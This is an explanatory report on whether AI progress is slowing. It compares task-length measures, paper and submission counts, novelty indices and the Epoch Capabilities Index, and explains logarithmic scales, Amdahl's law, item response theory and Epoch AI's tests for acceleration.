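# Is AI progress slowing? The measures, the evidence and the complementary innovations that further gains need

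## What it means for AI progress to slow, and what a complement is

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in what AI systems can do. Since about 2019 most of it has come from large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and can write, reason and produce computer code. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could finish programming tasks that take a person about two seconds, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could finish tasks that take about twelve hours. These estimates come from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that times human programmers on the same tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) compares them.

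Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether this growth is slowing, holding steady or speeding up. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people measure different things, or the same thing on different scales, and call all of it "progress".

### Four things that can slow

The inputs to AI research are the money, chips, electricity and researchers' time that AI companies put in. Research output includes new training methods, new model designs and findings that others can build on. Capability is what a finished model can do, which researchers usually judge with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. The effects are what happens outside the laboratory when people use the model, such as faster work, different jobs and more goods and services per hour of labour.

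The pace of any one of these can fall while the others hold steady. Research output can grow more slowly than inputs because discoveries get harder. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how AI companies long kept up a steady rate of improvement only by increasing staff and computing power exponentially, because each new gain in training efficiency took more work than the last. If a company in that situation stopped adding staff and chips, its research output would fall even if its researchers were as talented as before. Capability can also grow faster than research output for a while, since a company with enough money can train a larger model using known methods.

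AI can improve a lot without having much effect on the economy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of scientists, describes systems that had become substantially more capable since January 2025, and data-centre plans worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey looked for a matching change in American output per hour of work. The headline figure grew at an annualised 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. That measure grew 0.2% over the year. During the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, the headline figure grew about 3% a year. Frey's data end before the models of 2026 came out, so they are evidence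 of a lag only up to that point.

The reason to expect a lag is easier to see if AI progress is divided into stages, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan does in *AI as Normal Technology*. Invention yields methods and capabilities, such as the language model itself. Innovation turns them into products, such as an editor that writes code. Diffusion follows, beginning with early adopters, such as individuals who make simple apps with AI, and ending with people and organisations adapting to the technology. Each stage has its own speed, and an evaluation of a model cannot show whether the products that companies build on it are useful.

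### How a model is made and used

A developer builds a current model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error so that the next prediction is slightly better. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts problems and the training program rewards outputs that pass a check, such as a correct final answer or code that works. Developers produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mainly through heavy use of reinforcement learning. Inference means running the finished model. A model that writes ten pages of working uses more computing power per question than one that answers at once, but it often answers better. Developers now widely use extra computing power during inference, according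 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Gains can move from one stage to another. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same prediction error in pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 for general capability, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Anyone who had tracked only pretraining would have concluded that progress had stopped. It is harder to say how much reinforcement learning contributed by itself. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that developers scaled up reinforcement learning, spent more on inference and had models write out their reasoning within the same few months.

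### Level, rate and the choice of scale

The level of a measure is its value today. Its rate of change, or pace, is how much it changes in a month or a year, and acceleration is a change in that rate. In a slowdown, the level still rises, but by less each month or year.

Whether progress appears to slow depends on the scale of the chart. If a quantity doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, its yearly gains are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so its line on a linear chart gets steeper. A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal multiples, so the same quantity makes a straight line. Both charts are accurate. If a quantity instead rises by 10 each year, from 10 to 20, 30 and 40, its line is straight on a linear chart but flattens on a logarithmic one, because yearly growth falls from 100% to 50% to 33%.

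How fast METR's task lengths seem to be growing depends on whether the growth is counted in hours or doublings. GPT-5 could finish three-hour tasks in August 2025, and six months later Claude Opus 4.6 could finish twelve-hour tasks. Those six months added nine hours, three times as much as all earlier AI research combined. They added two doublings, compared with about five and a half in the 29 months between GPT-4, which managed four-minute tasks, and GPT-5. By that measure the pace still increased, but much less dramatically. Lee also points out that METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is wide enough to include either a slowdown or a large jump.

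Two analyses of METR's figures reached opposite conclusions partly because they used different scales. Epoch AI took the logarithm of each task length, so that steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, and found that something steeper predicted later models better than a straight line did. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, both on METR's measure and on two others. A fourth measure, which allows models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

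Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve, which climbs, passes a midpoint and then flattens out, to task lengths in ordinary units. Their midpoint fell in June 2025, which would mean that the slowdown had already begun. A fit in ordinary units gives most of the weight to the few models with the longest task lengths, whereas a fit in logarithms treats every doubling alike. Later results also fit the curve poorly. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice the height of its midpoint, and GPT-5 managed about three hours shortly after that midpoint, so the ceiling should have been roughly six hours at most. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 was double that. Ge and colleagues offered their curve as an alternative reading of the data, not a firm forecast, and granted that exponential growth might well continue.

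There is no natural unit of capability that would settle such arguments. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, but the score would be the same whether those 60 reflected a broad improvement in mathematics or were similar problems that all depended on one missing skill. Such scores can roughly rank models but cannot show whether this year's improvement was bigger than last year's, and combining many benchmarks into one index does not obviously fix this. The essay raises fewer objections to METR's task lengths, since hours exist outside the test. Yet hours measure human labour, and treating them as units of AI progress would imply that one half-year contained three times as much progress as the whole history of AI before it, which few people would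 accept.

The essay *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues for treating the logarithmic scale as the natural one, based on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. Models go from failing a typical test to mastering it over about one tenfold increase in effective compute, and the rise is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. This regularity is useful for forecasting, but it does not establish that every tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, let alone the same usefulness. A claim that AI progress is slowing therefore needs a stated measure and scale before anyone can check it.

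### Complements and bottlenecks

A complement is an input that raises the value of another input, so a shortage of one limits the gain from adding more of the other. In AI research, ideas for better training methods and the chips to test them on are complements, because new ideas are worth little to a team with no free chips. Intelligence also has complements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested asking what becomes the limiting factor once intelligence is abundant, and *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) builds an economic model around that question. Economists call technologies as broad as electricity general-purpose technologies, and many of the complements to such technologies are further inventions.

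A bottleneck is the part of a process that is not speeding up and so limits the speed of the whole. The standard formula is Amdahl's law, which goes back, as *AI's most important number has never been measured* recounts, to a four-page paper of 1967 on parallel processors. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time and that a share p of it becomes s times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p/s. Hence:

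overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80% of a job ten times faster, then p = 0.8 and s = 10, and the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, an overall speed-up of about 3.6. Making the same 80% a hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up only to 4.8, and even infinite speed cannot raise it above 1/(1 − p), which is 5. Extending the tenfold improvement from 80% of the job to 90% gives 5.3, so speeding up another tenth of the job helps more than unlimited speed on the original 80%. Speeding up a small share of a job saves little time, however large the improvement. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives an example in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a research project, so doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

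The formula assumes that nobody reorganises the work in response. Jones relaxes that assumption for a laboratory with a fixed budget. In one of his cases, a third of the money goes on machines, people do the tasks that machines cannot, and the tasks combine as in Amdahl's law. Infinitely productive machines would then raise the rate of progress by a factor of 2.25. Amdahl's law alone gives a factor of 1.5, and the laboratory gains another factor of 1.5 by spending the money it no longer needs for machines on human labour. This is still a modest gain from infinite productivity, and Jones thinks his own field shows the same limit. His computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but the understanding of economics has not advanced nearly that much.

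Whether such ceilings hold for AI depends on p, because better models take on more of the work as well as doing their existing share faster. If p reaches 0.99, the ceiling is 100. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a reason to expect some human share to persist. In its model, a task consists of many small decisions, some of them too new for the AI's training to cover, and a person has to specify, check and correct the work in proportion to its size. Human effort therefore grows in proportion to the size of the task as long as any such decisions remain, and becomes constant only when there are none. This result follows from the model's assumptions, which someone who expects AI to take over the checking too will reject.

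### The dispute

Some writers expect diminishing returns. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, although he still expects faster progress than nearly any other technology has seen. Others think progress is accelerating. Cotra relies on a METR investigation which found that capability at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributed most of the current speed to AI's own contribution, but the published version omits the reasons, so outsiders cannot test that claim. Still others accept that capability is rising but doubt that this is enough to change the economy. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues that growth depends on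 meeting human needs, not on what a technology can do. She notes that electricity generation makes up only about 2% of British output, although there would be no modern economy without it. Coyle could be right about the economy whether Naam or Cotra is right about AI research. Those two disagree more directly, about whether faster research can sustain itself or will need ever more people and chips.

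## Counting papers as a measure of research pace

Naam and Cotra disagree about the speed of AI research, and published papers are the longest record of that research. To measure speed from them, an analyst needs a database, a rule for deciding which papers are about AI, and a date for each one. The analyst then counts papers per year or, equivalently, measures the time between one paper and the next. This count measures research output, not capability, and it tracks the pace of new ideas only if the amount of new knowledge in an average paper stays about the same from year to year.

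### A speedometer built from preprints

In *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) built measures of this kind for 1993 to 2019. Their main source was arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, known as preprints, without waiting for peer review. Journals can take a long time to publish a paper, whereas arXiv records each submission to the second. In February 2020 they downloaded the records of all preprints in eight categories, including AI, language, computer vision and robotics, and matched these records to Semantic Scholar, a database that supplied citations, topics and an identity for each author. This left 116,813 preprints by 157,856 researchers.

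Their basic indicator, the Average Time Interval, is the mean gap between one preprint and the next within a year. If authors submit M preprints at times x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_M, then:

Average Time Interval = ((x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (x_M − x_{M−1})) / (M − 1) = (x_M − x₁) / (M − 1)

All the times cancel out except the earliest and the latest, which are almost a year apart. The indicator is therefore the 8,760 hours in a year divided by the number of papers. For 2019, with 33,396 preprints, that is 0.262 hours, or one preprint about every 16 minutes. Innovation Speed is the reciprocal, 3.8 preprints per hour. Despite the precise timestamps, neither figure adds information to an annual count. Tang and colleagues applied the same formula to new authors, using the time of each author's first preprint.

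With a third indicator, Update Speed, they tried to capture trial and error, which they looked for in authors' revisions. For a single preprint it is the number of versions divided by the time between the first version and the last, so three versions over 60 days make one version per 20 days. For a whole year, with g standing for each preprint's time per version, the formula is:

Update Speed = (M − 1) / ((g₁ + g₂) + (g₂ + g₃) + … + (g_{M−1} + g_M))

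The sum includes almost every preprint twice, so the resulting rate is about half what the single-paper definition would give. The level of this rate is therefore not informative, though its trend may be.

Tang and colleagues drew on earlier histories of the field to divide the period into four stages. The last is named after deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and is the basis of today's language models.

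| Stage | Years | Preprints per year | Days with at least one preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo | 1993–1999 | about 100 | 27% |
| Stable | 2000–2007 | 100 to 1,000 | 48% |
| Machine learning | 2008–2013 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 92% |
| Deep learning | 2014–2019 | about 10,000 | 100% |

In 1994, AI preprints appeared more than 39 hours apart on average. The 2019 rate was 148 times faster, which implies average growth of about 22% a year. For deep learning, the gap shrank from around 30 days to 0.87 hours. The paper reports this as a 1,064-fold increase, although its intervals imply a little over 800-fold. In 2019, 46,097 new authors appeared, or 5.26 per hour, about 175 times the 1994 rate. Authors had revised a third of that year's preprints at least twice, and the average wait for an update was 41 days. Preprints from 2000 to 2007 typically received their first citation after about a year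 and a half, compared with six to eleven weeks for those from 2019.

The figures for updates and first citations overstate the change because the data end in early 2020. A preprint from December 2019 had about two months to collect revisions, and any citation it received in that time was necessarily quick, whereas preprints from 2005 had fifteen years for late revisions and citations to raise their averages. Some of the growth in preprints also reflects the spread of arXiv itself. Lemire (2026) recounts in *Research paper overload* that physicists started the site in 1991 and that mathematicians and computer scientists followed gradually, so the early counts omit much of the AI research that appeared elsewhere.

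Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse what affects the speed. More researchers, more computing power, easier publishing and better ideas could all produce the same curve. The number of new authors grew by at least as large a factor as the number of preprints, so the speed-up seems to have come mostly from more researchers rather than more output per researcher. They also acknowledge that their data leave out people in AI companies who do not publish, an omission that matters more now than it did in 2019.

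### The counts since 2019

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on a broader database that includes journals and conference proceedings, and uses a program to classify papers by title and abstract. English-language AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or just under 9% a year. The 2024 total is about 29 papers an hour, but most are journal and conference papers, which Tang and colleagues did not count. The closest equivalent to their preprints is the 62,500 papers that Stanford HAI lists under repositories such as arXiv. That is about seven an hour, nearly twice the 2019 rate.

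The paper count grew by only 6.3% in 2024. Anyone judging by this count alone would have concluded that AI research was slowing just as developers began to release reasoning models, which improved faster. Where the research happens may explain part of the mismatch. Companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, while their share of notable new models kept growing. A company can improve its models with a training method it keeps to itself, which adds nothing to the count.

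More recent figures from conferences point the other way. ICLR (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, received 19,525 submissions for its 2026 meeting, 68% more than the 11,603 for 2025. For 2027 the figure is about 60,000. *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), from ACL Rolling Review, a service that reviews papers on language and AI, reports about 17,000 submissions for May 2026 alone. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers on arXiv in October 2026. That total covers every field, but it exceeds the number of AI preprints that Tang and colleagues found for all of 2019.

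Submissions are a less precise measure of research pace than publications. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the papers they had sent to ICLR (2026), and they often resubmit rejected papers to other conferences, where they are counted again. Acceptances at ICLR rose by 45%, much less than submissions, but that number depends partly on how many papers the organisers choose to accept.

### More papers and new ideas

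A rising paper count could reflect new ideas or small variations on old ones. Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction*, examined about 41 million research articles from 1965 to 2020 and distinguished displacing work from combining work. Displacing work replaces an older idea that served the same purpose, as Einstein's relativity did with Newtonian dynamics. Combining work joins ideas that serve different purposes, as the Global Positioning System did with satellites and radio navigation.

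To find displacing papers they use an index built from later citations. Let a be the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of the works in its reference list, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the older works. In its standard form the index is:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

A positive value means that most later papers that cited the paper did not also cite the work it built on, as if it had made that older work unnecessary. To find combining papers, Li and colleagues score each pair of journals in a paper's reference list by how unusual the pairing is. A paper counts as atypical if the most unusual tenth of its pairs all appear less often than expected.

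The share of displacing papers fell from 50% to 20% over the period, while the share of atypical papers rose from 35% to 55%. The tests are separate, so a paper can pass both or neither. Li and colleagues blame the decline in displacing papers on the way science is organised, with large teams dividing up a practical problem and using existing knowledge to solve it. They expect AI to hasten the decline unless that changes, because a machine with a vast memory is well suited to combining existing knowledge. They have no data on how scientists use AI, so this is conjecture.

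Changes in citing habits may also explain part of the fall in displacing papers. If authors lengthen their reference lists, they are more likely to cite a paper together with one of its sources, which raises b and lowers the index even if the research is as original as before. Research that combines existing work can also be important. Reasoning models, for example, came from joining two existing training methods.

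Li and colleagues pool all disciplines, so their shares do not show whether AI followed the same path. Tang and colleagues studied AI alone, but they sorted papers by citations rather than by whether they displaced earlier work. They found that a high-impact AI preprint, defined as one in the most-cited fifth of the collection, appeared every 67 days in 1994 and more than once every ten hours from 2015. Some papers would meet that definition even if every paper in the collection were trivial.

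Patents offer another check on novelty, though again not for AI alone. Sarica and Luo (2024), in *The Innovation Paradox*, traced four million technical terms through American patents and found that the average number of new terms per patent fell from 2.15 to 0.54 between 1981 and 2016. The new terms also became more similar in meaning to older ones. However, their method rated "deep learning" as adding little when the term first appeared, because it was so close to "neural network" and "machine learning". The similarity scores came from a language model trained on patents from the whole period, so they partly reflect how engineers came to use the term later. Since the measure gave a low score to the idea behind most of today's AI, it is a poor guide to which ideas will matter. Sarica and Luo also note that the performance of information technology grew exponentially while originality declined.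 That fits with other evidence that research productivity has fallen, and it means that novelty per document can fall without progress in what machines can do slowing.

### Papers that models write

The number of papers gave a rough idea of how much research people were doing when each paper took months of work, but AI has weakened that link. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027, the programme committee limited each author to five papers and required a video in which an author explains the work. Even so, the public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect.

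The number of theorists did not double in a year. The committee attributes the extra submissions to AI tools, which it says have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems, or make progress on them, without the authors understanding the problem. It also expects many more mediocre papers. The field has sped up only if the extra submissions are mostly sound results rather than filler, and the total of 1,665 does not show which they are.

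OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows that the number of papers can be a poor measure of results. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. In 2019, the entire AI field took about eight days to post 722 preprints. The results were a large advance for mathematics, but they could also have been published as 372 manuscripts, one per problem, or as a single volume.

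The organisers of ICLR point out that much of the rise in machine-learning papers came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research. In their view, people who cannot check a paper's claims can now generate "paper-shaped objects". About 20% of the submissions for 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, although some were excellent. At ACL Rolling Review, 38% of the submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record. Tang and colleagues had treated the arrival of new authors as a sign of talent entering the field, but it now worries the people who have to find reviewers.

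An editor at TMLR, a machine-learning journal, picked ten submissions that were already heading for rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their papers. This shows that such authors exist, but a sample chosen this way can't show how common they are.

Attempts to limit submissions also distort the count. ICLR now allows at most 20 papers per author and only one from a team without a qualified reviewer, and arXiv has introduced a cap of two submissions a month. STOC, on the other hand, requires authors to post every submission on arXiv before its deadline of 2 November, which will have added some papers to the October total. In TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), the editors announce that from January 2027 they will expect much more ambitious projects than they did a year or two ago, because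 AI lets researchers do more with the same effort. If authors respond by putting more research into each paper, the count could fall while research speeds up.

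## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Benchmarks measure capability more directly than paper counts do, but a single benchmark is a poor measure of pace. Scores cannot exceed 100%, and their growth slows well before that point, even if models are improving as fast as ever. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. They therefore place many benchmarks, easy and hard, on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

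### Why one benchmark seems to slow

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Item response theory gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ (sigma), defined as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

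Suppose that all the questions on a benchmark are equally hard, that a = 1, and that the best model's ability rises by one unit a year. The best model scores 50% in the year when its ability matches the questions' difficulty, then 73%, 88% and 95% over the next three years. The yearly gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then 7, although ability rises at a constant pace. The curve is symmetrical, so progress appears to accelerate in the three years before the midpoint, when the scores are 5%, 12% and 27%.

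An analyst who knows a and b can undo the distortion by solving the equation for ability:

θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)) / a

This turns the four scores back into equal yearly steps, but it works badly near the maximum score. On a test of 100 questions with a = 1, going from 73 to 74 correct answers adds 0.05 units to the ability estimate, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.7. Near the maximum, a single question with a wrong answer key could therefore look like most of a year's progress. The only real solution is a harder test and some way to connect it to the old one.

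### Building a common scale

The connection comes from models that have taken both tests. Suppose that both tests have a slope of 1, and that a model scores 88% on the old test and 50% on the new one. The new test is then two units harder. If a later model takes only the new test and scores 73%, it is one unit better than the first model and would have scored about 95% on the old test.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using a benchmark's overall score in place of the chance of answering one question. They estimated a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores. The estimates did not use the models' release dates or how much computing power went into them. Even so, the capability of the best models rose along a roughly straight line over time.

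The data do not determine the scale of the index. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than a score of 130, and the scale has no maximum.

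According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the role of the slope with two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles).

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
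| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

At about the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the best models would take less than a year to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but two and a half years on WeirdML. The same models would therefore seem to improve much faster to someone who followed only ARC-AGI than to someone who followed only WeirdML.

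A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the models they had in common, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. That is enough agreement to justify an index, but models can still have different strengths, so the result depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

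The choice of benchmarks can change how much progress an index shows, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra ranked first on the ECI with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. On Artificial Analysis' index, which uses a different set of tests, Astra only equalled GPT-5.6 Sol and scored five points below Fable 5.1 (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Astra's lead over Sol on the ECI amounts to about three and a half months of progress, while the Artificial Analysis index showed no progress between the two models.

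A combined index, like a single benchmark score, has no natural unit of capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) describes its scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A different S-shaped formula would keep roughly the same ranking of models but stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. This is a good reason to distrust small changes in the ECI's slope. A doubling of the slope is harder to dismiss, though the essay suggests that it too could be an artefact, since people design benchmarks around what current models can and cannot do.

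### The pace since 2023

Epoch AI first reported such a change around the end of 2025. The best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before, with the trend changing in April 2024. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026 Data* puts the earlier rate at about 8 points a year and the later rate at about 15.5. In September 2026, Epoch AI divided the data by type of model instead of by date. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025.

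The index shows no sign of a slowdown within the reasoning period. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. Eleven months later GPT-5 scored 150, a rise of about 15 points a year. Scores rose at about the same rate over the next thirteen months, to 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to record-setting models up to June 2026. The line reaches 165.3 when extended to the week of Astra's release, with a 90% range of 162 to 171, so Astra was almost exactly on trend.

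A week earlier, the same data could have suggested that progress had stalled. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 since early June, and by late August the trend line had risen two and a half points above it. The best score rises only when a model sets a record, so it always falls behind a rising trend between records. The longest such pause followed GPT-4, which led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). No later model had led for much more than three months.

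Scores are also least certain at the top of the scale, because few benchmarks are still hard enough. In 2025, Ho and colleagues counted the hardest tier of FrontierMath among the most challenging benchmarks in their data. They warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of such tests, because hardly any model had yet scored well on them. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on that tier. The 90% range for o1, from December 2024, is about 3 points wide, while Fable 5's is more than 6, or over five months of progress at the recent pace. This is partly because Fable 5 is further from the two models that anchor the scale, whose scores have no uncertainty by definition.

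Harder benchmarks keep arriving, and seven of those that Epoch AI added in early July 2026 feed into the ECI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. The best model scored 12% when the test came out on 1 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by 26 November. In the item response model, this is as large a gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 64%. Safety filters, rather than a lack of ability, cause some of the remaining failures by stopping the leading models from attempting certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

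Adding new tests gives scores room to rise again, but whoever selects the tests also decides what counts as capability. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect the most advanced models to matter less. A high index score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job competently. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two named in the title, which by then led the ECI.

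### Epoch's test for acceleration

A line drawn through past scores can fit well and still predict badly, especially if the analyst chooses the date of the break after seeing the data. In April 2026 Epoch AI therefore compared curves by how well they predicted the scores of models released later. The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics benchmarks (including FrontierMath and problems in the style of a school olympiad), and results from the second version of WeirdML.

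In the eight candidate curves below, y is the measure, t is time and the other letters are constants that the fit determines.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, with at most one bend | At most one change of pace, at a date the data choose |
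| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Gains that grow by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

For each measure, the researchers fitted all eight curves to the data up to an early cut-off, between January 2024 and January 2025, and recorded the errors in predicting later models. They then added the next observation and fitted the curves again, and so on to the end of the data. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. To check whether the results depended on how they selected models, they ran the test on four versions of the data. One included only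 record-setting models, for example, and another only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also removed observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

The reasoning split predicted best overall for the ECI, task lengths and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the curves that bend upwards did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test is good evidence that the pace rose but poor evidence about whether it is still rising. This matters a great deal for forecasts, because progress continues along a steeper straight line after a single step up, whereas the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity within a few years.

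WeirdML was the only measure for which a single straight line predicted best. Companies have not recently focused their training on its format of five attempts and no outside tools. If that explains the result, acceleration may be limited to the kinds of work developers have targeted. The other three measures cannot rule this out, because they are weighted towards such work and share some benchmarks. But the WeirdML result is also weak evidence, because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

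The test was better suited to finding acceleration than a slowdown. In six of the eight families, every rising curve is either straight or bends upwards, so only the other two, the reasoning split and the piecewise line, could have shown a slowdown. The candidates did not include an S-curve like the one Ge and colleagues fitted to task lengths.

Epoch AI's later scores also cast some doubt on the dividing line between reasoning and other models. The best non-reasoning score rose 11 points in a year, from 126.5 in February 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, which is not far below the pace of reasoning models. Non-reasoning models averaged only 6 points a year because GPT-4's score of 126.2, from March 2023, was barely beaten in the first year. That score has a 90% range of 121 to 130, and if the true figure was near the bottom, the best score rose considerably during that year too. The break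 in April 2024 also came five months before the first reasoning models, so those models may have sustained an acceleration that had already begun.

### The jump of spring 2026

Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI. According to an outside reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's program and added its own tests. AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public tests, so the link between the two sets is weak, and an AECI score is not directly comparable with an ECI score.

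In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic had fitted a trend line to the scores of its eight best earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later, and it scored only about 1.0 point above the line, within the normal margin of error.

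The size of the implied acceleration depends almost entirely on where the analyst starts the new trend. If it starts at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it starts at Opus 4.6, just over two months later, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. Both estimates depend on the same new data point, and neither would have shown much acceleration if Anthropic had finished the same model five months later.

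Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for the jump. It may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have been catching up after falling behind its rivals. Anthropic may also have increased its training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. A company can't repeat such an increase every two months, so if this explains the jump, it brought forward progress that was due later. Todd finds these explanations the most plausible.

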